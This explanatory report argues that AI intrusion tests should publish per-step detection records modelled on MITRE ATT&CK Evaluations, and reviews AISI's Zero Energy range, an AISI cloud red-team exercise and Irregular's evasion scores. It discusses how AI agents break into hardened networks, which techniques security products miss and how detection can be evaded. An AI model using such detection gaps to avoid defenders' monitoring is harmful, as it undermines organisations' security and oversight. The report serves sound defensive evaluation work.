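# Publishing a detection record for every step of an AI intrusion test

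## The MITRE tests, AI intrusion tests and the terms they use

ATT&CK Evaluations are public tests of security software. MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, carries out a scripted attack on a test network and publishes how each product responded to each small step. AI intrusion studies instead measure how far an AI agent can break into a computer network and move through it. Most report whether the agent reached its goal, but include far less about what the network's defences registered along the way.

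### The ATT&CK catalogue

The MITRE tests take their name from ATT&CK, a free public catalogue of what attackers do. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisation began the catalogue in 2013 for a research project on detecting intruders who were already inside a Windows network. The project needed a common language for the people playing the attackers and those playing the defenders. MITRE's staff draw the entries mainly from published threat intelligence and incident reports, and update the catalogue twice a year.

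ATT&CK sorts behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is the attacker's aim, and a technique is a method of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques, which describe the method more narrowly.

For example, an accountant receives an email that seems to come from a supplier and opens the attached invoice, which starts the attacker's program. The tactic is Initial Access, because the attacker wants a first foothold in the company. The technique is Phishing, which MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) describes as social engineering delivered electronically, meaning tricking people with messages. The sub-technique is Spearphishing Attachment. Phishing has three other sub-techniques, for malicious links, messages sent through outside services such as social media, and phone calls.

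A procedure, the level below a sub-technique, is the particular way one attacker carried it out. MITRE's entry on attachments lists well over a hundred procedures. In one, the hacking group Sandworm Team got its first foothold for the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electric power companies by emailing Microsoft Office files. Procedures matter for detection because two attackers can use the same technique and leave quite different traces. *Methodology Overview*, published by MITRE Engenuity, the subsidiary that ran the evaluations for some years, gives this as the reason for performing the same behaviour in several ways within one test. Readers can therefore learn little from an ATT&CK label alone about how hard an action was to catch.

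MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks in the current version of the catalogue, dated 13 October 2026. The same release added an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. The tactics have no fixed order, so the catalogue also works for an AI agent whose route nobody planned. An intruder can steal a password, look around, and then steal more passwords, and each action still gets its own label.

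### What the defences register

Most products in the MITRE tests are endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR software runs on a company's computers, where it records activity, raises alerts and can block attacks.

When the accountant opens the false invoice, Microsoft Word might start PowerShell, a command tool that comes with Windows, and PowerShell might then contact an unfamiliar server. An EDR product can store both events with their times and the user's name. This stored activity is called telemetry, and it shows that something happened without marking it as malicious. If the software also flags the sequence as suspicious or malicious, it has raised an alert. In its entry on attachments, MITRE advises connecting the whole chain of events, from the email's arrival through the saved file and the new process to the outgoing traffic. Some of these events are ordinary on their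 own, since accountants routinely save attachments.

Telemetry helps someone who already has a reason to look, and an alert gives them that reason. The result "None" means that the product collected no data and issued no notification, according to Kaspersky, a Russian security company that took part in the second round of the MITRE tests. For an investigator who arrives the next morning, this is much worse than telemetry without an alert, because the product holds no trace of the action.

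Alerts go to a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's systems, decides which alerts point to a real attack, and responds, for instance by cutting a computer off from the network. The team has limited time, and some alerts are false positives, triggered by harmless activity. Too many alerts cause alert fatigue, in which people begin to miss the ones that matter. MITRE has changed its tests to account for this. The 2024 round looked at false positive rates (MITRE, 2024), and the next round gave more weight to reliable alerts that contain the information a security team needs to act (MITRE, 2025). A test without a security team still cannot show whether anybody would have read an alert in time.

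Researchers run such tests in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for attack and defence exercises. A range has computers, user accounts and files, but often few or no people working on them. Kaspersky raised this point about the MITRE tests and suggested that MITRE also simulate ordinary users, because real computers always carry legitimate activity and a product has to distinguish the attack from it without raising false alarms. An alert in a range without such users is weaker evidence than the same alert in a busy office.

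### ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018

MITRE has run ATT&CK Evaluations since 2018. Vendors enter their products voluntarily and pay a fee. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes how MITRE's analysts choose a real attacker, break down its methods and tools from public threat intelligence, and rebuild them as an intrusion scenario. Other staff build an imitation of a victim's network and carry out the attack there in a set order. MITRE then publishes a result for every sub-step, the smallest unit of the scripted attack that gets its own result, but gives no scores or rankings.

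MITRE (2018) published the first results on 29 November. It had tested EDR products from seven vendors, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, against an imitation of APT3, a Chinese hacking group. The format was unusual for its time. Dark Reading's *MITRE Changes the Game in Security Product Testing* reported that the vendors' own staff operated the products while MITRE's team sat beside them and documented each tool's configuration and what it did or did not detect. Mark Dufresne of Endgame, one of the seven vendors, told the magazine that the established laboratories mainly checked whether a product blocked particular malicious files, and that those tests missed a large part of what attackers do.

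The programme grew quickly. MITRE (2020) reported on 21 vendors in the second round, which imitated APT29, a group that analysts link to the Russian government. Later rounds did not always imitate a single named group. In 2024 MITRE imitated two families of ransomware, programs that lock a victim's files for money, and North Korean methods of attacking Apple computers. The 2025 round had one scenario based on the criminal group Scattered Spider and another based on the Chinese espionage group Mustang Panda, and it included attacks on cloud systems for the first time.

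The number of vendors taking part in the main series, which tests products for large organisations, fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*).

Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on developing their products. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, agreed that taking part requires a great deal of vendors' staff time and conceded that MITRE may have made that year's test too hard. A yearly forum in which vendors helped to set the test's aims had also lapsed. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which did take part in 2025, called the tests "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily on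 publicity rather than on better security.

Gofman mostly objected to what vendors do with the results. Gofman still thought it valuable to test products against attackers' actual methods, but called MITRE's version outdated and too narrowly concerned with individual computers. The research firm Forrester observed in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* that many security practitioners struggle to interpret the results, because there is a lot of data and MITRE has not said which outcomes are better. Anyone who copies the format for AI agents will have the same problem. They will also take on some of the work of running the evaluations, which Clancy said involves 12 to 15 people at MITRE.

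### An AI agent in place of the script

In these tests, an AI agent is a language model connected to software that can run commands. The model receives a goal, such as obtaining a certain file, and writes a command. The software runs the command on a computer in the range and returns the output as text. The model reads the output and writes the next command, and this repeats until the model reaches the goal, gives up or runs out of time. A run is one complete attempt. An action is one or more commands within a run that serve a single immediate purpose on a single target, such as three commands that together list the user accounts on one server.

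An action is the counterpart of MITRE's sub-step. MITRE's staff write the sub-steps before the test, so they know what each product should register and when. An agent, however, chooses its actions as it goes, and two runs by the same agent can take different routes. Researchers can therefore establish what the agent did only afterwards, and then check what the defences registered.

Many studies leave out that second half. Suppose a research group builds a range of thirty computers, installs an EDR product on them, and gives two agents the task of copying the payroll file from a server, starting from an ordinary employee's account. Each agent gets the file in six of ten attempts, so the group reports a success rate of 60 per cent for both. That rate doesn't show that the first agent set off forty alerts before it had the file in each successful run, while the second set off none.

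The two agents are very different intruders for a company with a working security operations centre. Its staff would have had forty chances to notice the first agent and stop it, so 60 per cent probably overstates how often that agent would succeed against a defended network. The second agent's success rate might be only slightly below 60 per cent there. The success rate does not show this difference, and would not even if the group ran a thousand attempts instead of ten.

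Publishing the number of alerts next to the success rate would help, but the total doesn't show when the alerts came. Suppose the first agent set off all forty alerts in the opening minutes, while it was searching the network for computers. The defenders would have had most of the run to respond. They would have had almost no time if the alerts had come in the last few seconds, as the agent was copying the file. SE Labs, a British testing company, makes a similar distinction in PIVOT, a test of security products that it announced in September 2026. Poireault quotes the company as wanting to separate products that interrupt an attack before serious harm from products that detect activity but still let the attacker move further in.

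The second agent's zero is just as hard to interpret. The EDR product may have stored all of the agent's commands as telemetry, in which case an analyst could reconstruct the whole intrusion the next day, or it may have stored nothing. Or someone may have forgotten to turn the product on at the payroll server, in which case the zero is due to the range's setup rather than the agent's stealth.

To tell these cases apart, a reader needs a detection record, with an entry for each action that states what the agent did and what the defences registered, and gives evidence for both. For example, an entry might state that the agent listed the administrator accounts on the payroll server and that the EDR product stored the command as telemetry but raised no alert, with a log extract as evidence. Should AI intrusion studies publish such a record?

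Researchers who publish a detection record for every step of an AI intrusion test also have to decide what to hold back. The record can be an information hazard, a risk of harm that comes from spreading true information. An entry showing that a named product registered nothing helps the vendor repair the product, but it also helps an intruder get past it. The decision is easier for MITRE because its scripts imitate attackers whose methods are already largely public, so MITRE Engenuity (2023) could make its plans for imitating them freely available along with the results. An AI agent, however, may put together a route that nobody has published. Researchers could withhold such details from everyone, or they could use graded access, in which vendors, government bodies and the general public each receive a different amount of the record.

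## What MITRE publishes for each attack step and what outsiders found in it

MITRE already publishes something close to a detection record, with an entry for each product at each sub-step. The 2022 round tested 30 vendors on 109 sub-steps (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation*), which makes 3,270 pairs of product and sub-step. Outsiders have used such entries to check vendors' advertising and to work out how much of an attack an investigator could have reconstructed.

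### One published result, field by field

MITRE Engenuity (2022) wrote a guide to help buyers of security software read the results. Readers choose a vendor, an imitated attacker and a scenario to see a table with a row for each sub-step. An entry from the 2018 round, which imitated APT3, shows what a row covers.

The row begins with the step, which is a stage of the attack, and one of its several sub-steps. In sub-step 19.B.1, MITRE's staff compressed a file they had collected earlier into an archive called old.rar, to prepare it for removal from the network. They used a copy of the compression program WinRAR under the false name recycler.exe. The row also gives the ATT&CK tactic, here Exfiltration (getting data out), and the technique, which ATT&CK then called Data Compressed.

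MITRE then gives the detection category, its label for how much the product registered. The first round started with seven products and later grew to twelve. All twelve registered the archiving in some form, but only four raised an alert about it. RSA's product, for instance, recorded that recycler.exe had run, along with the full command, but did not mark it as suspicious.

The detection criteria are what a product had to show before MITRE counted the sub-step as detected. They can be strict. In another sub-step of the same round, a script read system information from the registry, the Windows settings database. Endgame's product could display the script and the relevant function, but MITRE recorded "None" because someone had to retrieve the events by hand. A reader who saw only the label would conclude that the product had no trace of the script.

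The data source is the kind of recorded activity behind the detection, such as a new process, a changed file or network traffic. Defenders can use it to learn which logs they need to keep. MITRE did not publish this field in 2018. Shen and colleagues counted nine distinct data sources in the second round and 41 in 2022, although processes, files and network traffic remained among the most common.

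MITRE publishes a screenshot of the product with each detection, so readers can check MITRE's label against what an analyst would have seen. The screenshots also show details that MITRE has no category for, such as whether the product displayed an event alone or as part of a chain. MITRE Engenuity calls its collection of product screenshots the largest in the world.

MITRE publishes each vendor's configuration on a separate page. This matters more now that many vendors no longer enter an EDR tool alone. Forrester noted that in the 2025 round, Trend Micro combined modules for endpoint, network and cloud security, while Cyberani entered a set of tools from its managed service. Two vendors in that round can therefore receive the same label while using very different amounts of tooling.

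Readers can also download the results as JSON, a structured text format that suits automatic analysis. The fields in MITRE's record are a reasonable core for an AI agent's record, which would need further fields.

This applies to the detection tests, in which MITRE lets the attack run to the end so that every sub-step gets a result. Vendors can also enter protection tests, in which the product may block the attack. For those, MITRE publishes whether and at what point the product stopped the attack.

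### Detection categories and modifiers

MITRE used five main detection categories in 2022. The table gives Shen and colleagues' summary of what each one means, with the 2018 archive as an illustration.

| Category | What the product registered | What this could mean for the archive |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing that met the criteria, although the product was running on the computer | No usable trace of recycler.exe |
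| Telemetry | The event, without a judgement | A stored entry that recycler.exe ran |
| General | The event, marked as malicious | An alert about recycler.exe that gives no reason |
| Tactic | The event, marked as malicious, with the attacker's aim | An alert about an attempt to take data out |
| Technique | The event, marked as malicious, with the aim and the method | An alert that someone is compressing files in order to take them out |

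MITRE also used the label Not Applicable where a vendor had no software for the type of computer under attack. In 2022, eight of the 30 vendors did not support Linux, so they have no results for the sub-steps on the Linux computer.

MITRE qualifies the categories with two modifiers. One of them, "Delayed", means that the detection appeared well after the action. In the archive example, CrowdStrike's product raised an alert, and the company's analysts also reported the archive by email. MITRE marked the email as delayed. The modifier doesn't give the length of the delay, so readers can't tell whether it was ten minutes or half a day.

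"Configuration change" means that the detection appeared only after the vendor had adjusted the product during the test. Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* says that in the 2024 round, vendors could repeat parts of the attack on an optional fourth day to try for a better result. Such a detection shows what the product can do once its makers know what to look for, but it is weak evidence of what a customer would have had on the first day.

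### A "100 per cent" claim and 174 sub-steps

The value of the individual entries is clearest when they are used to check a vendor's summary. In 2021 CrowdStrike announced that it had 100 per cent detection coverage in the round that imitated the criminal groups Carbanak and FIN7. The claim referred to the attack's 20 steps, which MITRE had divided into 174 sub-steps. Shen and colleagues checked the claim against those sub-steps.

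CrowdStrike's product missed 22 of the 174 sub-steps. The other 152 were visible, but it raised no alert for 88 of them, so it raised alerts for 64 sub-steps, or 37 per cent of the total.

Shen and colleagues write that the claim does not align with the results. It could still be true in a narrow sense, because a vendor can call a step detected if its product registered just one of the sub-steps. The test had 174 sub-steps in 20 steps, so a product that registered only one sub-step in each step would have missed 154, and its vendor could still advertise the same 100 per cent.

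The 37 per cent figure also needs some care, because the paper's numbers don't match. Elsewhere in the paper, Shen and colleagues say that CrowdStrike raised alerts for 46.2 per cent of its visible sub-steps, but 64 out of 152 is 42.1 per cent. The difference is too small to make the advertisement's claim true.

A low share of alerts is not always a fault. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* points out that some security teams want a product that records every part of an attack without raising an alert for each. Ordinary employees also do many of the same things as the sub-steps. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* gives the example of AppleScript, a tool for automating tasks on Apple computers, which MITRE used in the 2024 test to generate harmless activity. Raising an alert for every script would increase a product's detection count but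 make it miserable to use.

CrowdStrike ranked above FireEye, another vendor in the round, on visibility, with its product registering 87.4 per cent of the sub-steps and FireEye's 78.2 per cent. But FireEye's product raised an alert for 90.3 per cent of the sub-steps it registered, about twice CrowdStrike's share, so the ranking depends on the measure used. A company whose analysts search stored data every day might sensibly prefer CrowdStrike's product, while a company with two overworked administrators might prefer FireEye's.

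Shen and colleagues tried to capture more of this in a score of their own, which they call confidence. It gives 4 points for each detection at the Technique level, 3 for Tactic, 2 for General and 1 for Telemetry, and divides the sum by the highest score possible for the visible sub-steps:

confidence = (4 × Technique + 3 × Tactic + 2 × General + 1 × Telemetry) / (4 × visible sub-steps)

Suppose two products each register four sub-steps. The first identifies the exact technique for two of them and stores the other two as telemetry, so it scores (8 + 2) / 16, or 62.5 per cent. The second raises two Tactic alerts and two General alerts, so it scores (6 + 4) / 16, also 62.5 per cent. The scores match even though the first product raised no alert for half of the sub-steps it registered and the second raised one for all of them. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and say that others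 could adjust them. Different weights would separate these two products but make some other pair look alike. The score also leaves out the sub-steps that a product missed, because it divides by only the visible ones.

Vendors' claims have since become harder to fault on the count of sub-steps. Sophos reports that its product detected all 90 sub-steps in the 2025 round, 86 of them at the Technique level. According to a footnote, the 100 per cent detection figure comes from the "Configuration Change" run. If that run worked like the extra day in 2024, Sophos's engineers had already adjusted the product to the attack. SecurityWeek found several other vendors advertising 100 per cent in particular categories of the same round.

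Such scores no longer separate the products much. Techzine reports that two-thirds of participants in 2024 had detection rates below 50 per cent, while the average in 2025 was almost 100 per cent, after the weaker ones had left. Comparing the two years without accounting for those departures could overstate how much the industry improved.

### Rebuilding the attack from the list

MITRE lists the sub-steps in the order its staff carried them out. The list doesn't show which sub-steps depended on which, and some matter far more than others.

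In the first scenario of the 2022 round, the victim opens an emailed Word document. Hidden code in the document downloads a malicious program library, adb.dll. The Windows program rundll32.exe then loads the library, and the rest of the attack on that computer runs from there. If a product doesn't record the loading of adb.dll, an investigator has nothing to connect the document to the later theft of information. Word also loads another library, VBDUI.DLL, but an investigator who misses that can still follow the whole attack. Each of these two events is one row in MITRE's table, and detecting either adds the same amount to a product's total.

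Shen and colleagues rebuilt these dependencies for the 2022 round from the published techniques and MITRE's public plans for the attacks. They first set aside sub-steps that only describe a feature of another action, such as the encryption of a connection, and kept those that acted on something, for example by starting a process or writing a file. They then linked a sub-step to an earlier one if the earlier one had started the process that carried it out or written a file that it read. This turned the list of sub-steps into a graph, a network of points connected by arrows.

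For each product, they kept only the sub-steps it had registered and counted the separate pieces left in the graph. The attack involved six computers, so a good record should leave six pieces, one for each computer, or five for the eight products without Linux support. More pieces than that meant that the registered sub-steps on at least one computer were no longer all connected.

Twenty-five of the 30 products passed. Rapid7's record was split into 13 pieces, Cylance's into 11 and Cisco's into 10. Among the products without Linux support, Deep Instinct's record was in nine pieces and ReaQta's in six. The researchers concluded that most vendors can see the connections between parts of an attack.

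That goes somewhat beyond the test. The researchers drew the links themselves, using MITRE's plans. They showed that most products had stored enough for a person to reconstruct the attack, but not that the products made the connections. To check that, they had to look at the screenshots. SentinelOne's screenshots showed detections as part of a graph of the attack, and Deep Instinct's did not. Outsiders could not have checked whether products made the connections if MITRE had published only the categories.

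They found a second way to use the order of events in the protection tests. MITRE ran nine such tests in 2022, and 22 vendors took part. In the first, which used the Word document, 21 of the 22 products stopped the attack. In the second, MITRE's staff logged in to a computer with a stolen password, then downloaded and started a malicious program. Again 21 products stopped the attack, so both tests have a protection rate of 95.5 per cent.

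But the products stopped the two attacks at different points. Most blocked the first attack when the user opened the document, and 19 had blocked it by the time Word had downloaded and started the malicious files. In the second attack, only half had reacted by the time the malicious program started and connected to the attackers' server. The rest reacted only once the program was collecting information about the system. Shen and colleagues suspect the products had too little evidence to act on earlier, because the third sub-step of that attack was visible to only about 64 per cent of them.

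They also argue that products need to connect events to defend well. Their evidence is that MITRE cut one long attack into four separate tests, and products blocked three of the four less often than the first two tests. In the worst case, where the attackers copied the contents of the main disk and the registry, only 12 of 22 products reacted. But the researchers also say the lower rates may be because those three tests used quieter methods that resemble an administrator's normal work. The fourth test was cut from the same attack and also lacked its context, yet 20 of 22 products blocked it. The published results can't separate the effect of missing context from the effect of stealth. To do that, MITRE would have to run the same quiet actions both alone and as part of a longer attack.

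### Which techniques the products registered

Shen and colleagues also grouped the entries by technique rather than vendor. For each technique, they calculated its visibility, the share of results in which a product registered it at all, and its analytic coverage, the share of those visible results that went beyond telemetry. Four techniques from the Carbanak and FIN7 round show the range of both measures.

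| Technique | Visibility | Alerts among visible results |
|---|---|---|
| Network Share Discovery (looking for shared folders) | 100% | 90.1% |
| Email Collection | 95.2% | 37.5% |
| Access Token Manipulation (borrowing another user's rights) | 42.9% | 80.6% |
| Exfiltration Over C&C Channel (sending data out over the attackers' own connection) | 43.7% | 22.6% |

The products nearly always recorded Email Collection, but most raised no alert because it looks like everyday use. They collected fewer traces of Access Token Manipulation, but when they did collect them, they usually recognised the action as malicious. A vendor would need to improve its judgement in the first case and its data collection in the second, and could not tell which was needed from a single detection rate. Intruders could also use the same table for their own purposes, so publishing misses needs separate consideration.

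Shen and colleagues conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring coverage, and would prefer one closer to the individual implementation. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, every product registered Archive Collected Data, the technique of packing up stolen files, but in 2022 only one product in 30 did. MITRE's staff had carried out the technique by a different procedure, which probably explains the drop.

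Even a single product could produce different results for similar actions. In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, AhnLab's product raised alerts on some files that PowerShell downloaded but had no trace of others downloaded from the same address. Summarizing these results as "detects malicious downloads" would have left out the files it missed.

The median confidence score for techniques rose from 50 per cent in the second round to 72 per cent in the third and 88 per cent in 2022. Shen and colleagues read this as progress by the industry, and some of it surely is. AhnLab's visibility, for example, rose from 52 to 76 per cent between the third round and 2022. But the attacks, the participants and the vendors' experience of the test also changed each time.

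Chelmo (2026), in *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK® Evals*, accuses vendors of entering products in a "MITRE Mode", with settings that no customer would use. Chelmo, a marketing director at the security company Exabeam, also writes that many vendors built a leaked version of MITRE's testing tool into their products' threat intelligence before the 2023 round, but gives no source for this claim. If the claim is right, those products could recognise the test itself, and their results would be weak evidence of how they handle an unfamiliar attack. The configuration-change modifier would not flag this preparation, because it happened before the test began.

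### Counting the alerts

Shen and colleagues could not work out how many false alarms a product would have raised, because MITRE did not publish the number. They considered this a serious gap, since the number of false alarms largely determines how many people a company needs to run the product. In 2024 MITRE added background noise and measures of efficiency, as MITRE Engenuity had announced in the call for participants, and outsiders could then ask how much a security team would have had to read.

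Forrester's *Go Beyond the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation* found that one vendor's product raised over a million alerts in three scenarios, while a few others covered each attack in full with fewer than ten. Even among alerts of high or critical severity, one vendor had more than 5,000 and others had under ten.

Forrester then used the counts to estimate the cost of storing the alerts. Many companies pay to store copies of their alerts in a central system that combines data from all their security products. Forrester assumed that an alert takes up one kilobyte and that a gigabyte costs 30 cents. If the ransomware LockBit struck 10,000 computers, storage would cost from $0.006 with some vendors to $471.192 with others.

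At 30 cents a gigabyte, $0.006 pays for 20,000 alerts, or two per computer, and $471 pays for about 1.57 billion, or some 157,000 per computer. A company with 10,000 infected computers could easily afford $471, but no team could read 1.57 billion alerts, or find the important ones while the ransomware was spreading. Forrester mentions the burden on incident responders, but its dollar figures make the problem look much smaller than it is.

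In the 2025 round, products from CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of detections per scenario, while those from Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester explains that the products with few alerts did not necessarily miss more, because vendors increasingly group related alerts into one case. But a product that missed most of the attack would also raise few alerts, so readers need the sub-step entries as well as the alert count to tell which happened.

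MITRE also included a test in 2025 in which all the activity was harmless. Products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it. Sophos also detected all 90 sub-steps in that round.

### A public database from the first round

The consulting firm Security Risk Advisors turned the JSON files from MITRE's first round into a small public database. According to Ecosyste.ms' *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation DB*, the firm created it on 7 December 2018, eight days after MITRE published the first results.

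Each entry gives the vendor, the technique and a yes or no for every detection category. Other columns record modifiers such as "tainted", MITRE's term at the time for data that a product had linked to an earlier alert. The firm supplied ready-made queries with the data. One lists the techniques that the most products missed completely, and another does the same but counts only judgements about behaviour as detections, not telemetry. A security team could also look up a few techniques it was worried about and compare how each product handled them.

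In an accompanying post, *A Closer Look at MITRE ATT&CK Evaluation Data*, Perotti and Pinch advised organisations to research the differences between vendors thoroughly before choosing one. The database makes this comparison quick, but it has no columns for the sub-step, procedure or screenshot, which helped make the original entries informative. If a product registered one way of compressing a file and missed another, a user would see two different results for the same technique and would have to check the original files to find out why.

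The firm last changed the database in February 2019. Extending it to later rounds would have meant redesigning the columns, because MITRE had changed the categories.

### Changes between rounds and access to the data

MITRE's first round had six detection categories. Later rounds kept "None" and "Telemetry", but not "Indicator of Compromise", "Enrichment", "General Behavior" and "Specific Behavior" in their original form. Shen and colleagues report that MITRE never published a conversion from the old categories to the new ones.

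An example from the 2018 archive shows why converting results to the 2022 categories is difficult. Carbon Black's product labelled recycler.exe with the correct ATT&CK technique but raised no alert, and MITRE called this Enrichment. Under the 2022 definitions, the lack of an alert would suggest Telemetry, the lowest of the four positive categories, while the correct label would suggest Technique, the highest.

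The way of counting changed too, as these figures from Shen and colleagues show.

| Round | Imitated attackers | Vendors | Sub-steps | Detections recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | APT3 | 12 | 136 | 1,970 |
| 2019 | APT29 | 21 | 134 | 3,982 |
| 2020 | Carbanak and FIN7 | 29 | 174 | 7,350 |
| 2022 | Wizard Spider and Sandworm | 30 | 109 | 3,098 |

The number of detections fell by more than half between the last two rounds, although one more vendor took part. The last round had over a third fewer sub-steps, and MITRE counted only the most detailed detection of each sub-step, where it had previously counted several. The drop in the last column therefore does not mean that products became much worse at detecting attacks.

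Later rounds kept Technique as the top level, but by 2025 the record included a separate run after configuration changes. MITRE also dropped one of the seven protection tests because an administrator's legitimate changes were too hard to tell from an attacker's. Forrester had to explain to readers why that test has no results.

Each change has a reason, and several fixed faults that critics had pointed out, but readers have to learn the record again. The vendor CyCraft wrote a detailed explanation of the categories for the APT29 round, and a year later had to write *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* to explain what had changed. Chelmo complains that even experienced professionals find the shifting presentation hard to interpret, and that vendors read the data like a Rorschach test, each seeing something different.

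The same post, dated 13 January 2026, reports that the raw JSON file for the 2025 round was not accessible about a month after MITRE released the results. Readers could still look at the website, but checking a vendor's claim across 90 sub-steps and 11 vendors is slow without the file. MITRE publishes its judgements and the screenshots, but Shen and colleagues note that it does not release the underlying system logs and network records. A company with a new product therefore cannot test it on the same data, and a researcher who doubts a "None" cannot search the logs for a trace that MITRE's staff overlooked.

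SE Labs has chosen to be less open with PIVOT, its rival test. Poireault reports that SE Labs will let analysts at Gartner and Forrester examine the underlying evidence before it publishes the results, which it expects to do in January 2027. This will give buyers a second opinion, but academic researchers could do the kind of work that Shen and colleagues did only if SE Labs also released the individual entries.

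MITRE's own 2026 round is due to change the format again. MITRE Center for Threat-Informed Defense's conference announcement, *RSAC Conference 2026* (2026), promised "a unified scoring framework" and "no vendor-controlled results". The first phrase suggests that MITRE is moving away from its long refusal to give scores, but the announcement does not explain how the framework works or whether it will produce a single number. The second may be a response to complaints about special settings and repeated attempts. At least one vendor, Field Effect (2026), announced in May that it was taking part.

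As of 5 December 2026, MITRE does not appear to have published results or raw data from the round. It released the previous year's results on 10 December, so the new ones may come soon.

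## What AI intrusion studies publish about detection today

AI intrusion studies have no common way of reporting detection. In 2026, one testing company reported it as a single percentage, while one group of researchers published the time and trigger of the first detection in each run. Both give far less detail than MITRE's format, which includes a separate result for every sub-step.

### A hardened network without a security team

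The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest cyber range so far.

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists protections including a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (security software on the computers themselves). Each agent started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login for it. The goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research part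 of the company.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra in November with its safeguards against misuse switched off. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra still reached the goal in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. An unrelated fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

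Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a test on a range that had automated endpoint protection but no security operations centre, and where neither people nor AI responded to incidents. The paper concludes that the test therefore provides no evidence about whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access on a live network.

The endpoint protection could still have raised alerts while the agents worked. Thesis9 gives success rates, times and costs but no alerts, and Zorz's list of caveats from AISI's technical report doesn't include any alerts either. Neither account shows whether the software missed the agents or flagged them when nobody was there to respond.

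GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours, so an early alert would have given a security team many hours to step in.

A detection record would also show how well the software detected new methods. AISI said the two successful models did original security research, in which they formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen this in its ranges before. Security products often look for patterns their makers already know, so these actions would be a particularly informative test.

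AISI disclosed more about the defences than about how they responded. It turned off one set of Windows security features because they did not work well on the range's virtual machines, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the agents more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. Readers can use these details to judge how far the success rate applies elsewhere. To interpret an alert, or the lack of one, they would also need to know whether the endpoint product was set to block malicious activity or only to report it.

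The emphasis on success makes sense given what AISI wanted to find out. OpenAI rates both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest risk level. According to Thesis9, one criterion for that level is being able to devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from only a general goal. An agent can meet this criterion even if its activity is easy to detect.

### Two alerting systems in AISI's own cloud

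AISI had said more about alerts after a smaller exercise, in which its staff used AI models to attack its own systems. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week search for security mistakes in a staging version of AISI's research platform, a separate test copy with no real data.

The staff used the models in three ways. In the first, a model read the platform's source code and reported possible flaws. In the second, an agent worked on its own inside the staging system, starting with an ordinary researcher's access and trying to reach data that a researcher should not see. In the third, a security researcher guided a model and approved each action before it ran. Both the lone agent and the guided model found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data, and one model found it for less than £150.

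The staging system had the same detection systems and defences as the live one. One of these, a basic commercial alerting system, flagged none of the lone agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system, which scanned the cloud platform and had a small sensor on its computers, flagged some of the agent's more aggressive behaviour. AISI gives two examples: repeated attempts to assume credentials and unexpected network traffic.

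This evidence is useful because it comes from a working organisation's defences rather than from a range. It also shows that two detection systems can respond very differently to the same intruder. But "did not flag" could mean either Telemetry or None in MITRE's terms.

The result for the advanced system is also hard to use. AISI does not give the number of alerts, their times or the actions that caused them. If they all came from failed attempts, the five steps that worked could have gone unnoticed. But the first of those steps might have set off an alert, giving a security team the chance to stop the attack before the agent reached any data. AISI names neither system, so other organisations can't check whether they rely on the basic one. It has fixed the flaw, and gives no reason for leaving out these details.

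The account also gives no separate detection results for the sessions that a researcher guided. Comparing those results with the results for the agent working alone would have shown whether human guidance makes an AI intruder harder to detect, which matters because real attackers can also guide their agents.

### Irregular's evasion score

The security company Irregular tested evasion directly but published only an average. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers three sets of tests that the company ran with OpenAI. One set, the Atomic Challenges, consists of short, well-defined tasks in network attacks, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evasion.

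OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent on evasion, and its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 51 per cent. Astra's average success rate on long attack scenarios was 59 per cent, compared with Sol's 27 per cent, and it solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with Sol's 34. If the evasion score is a good measure, Astra is much better than Sol at attacking but about as good at hiding. That would be good news for defenders, but they can't check it from a single evasion score.

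Irregular does not name the defences in the evasion tasks or break the score down by task. A model that always got past one product and never got past another would average 50 per cent, and so would a model that got past each product half the time. The first product would give a company no protection against the first model but some protection against the second.

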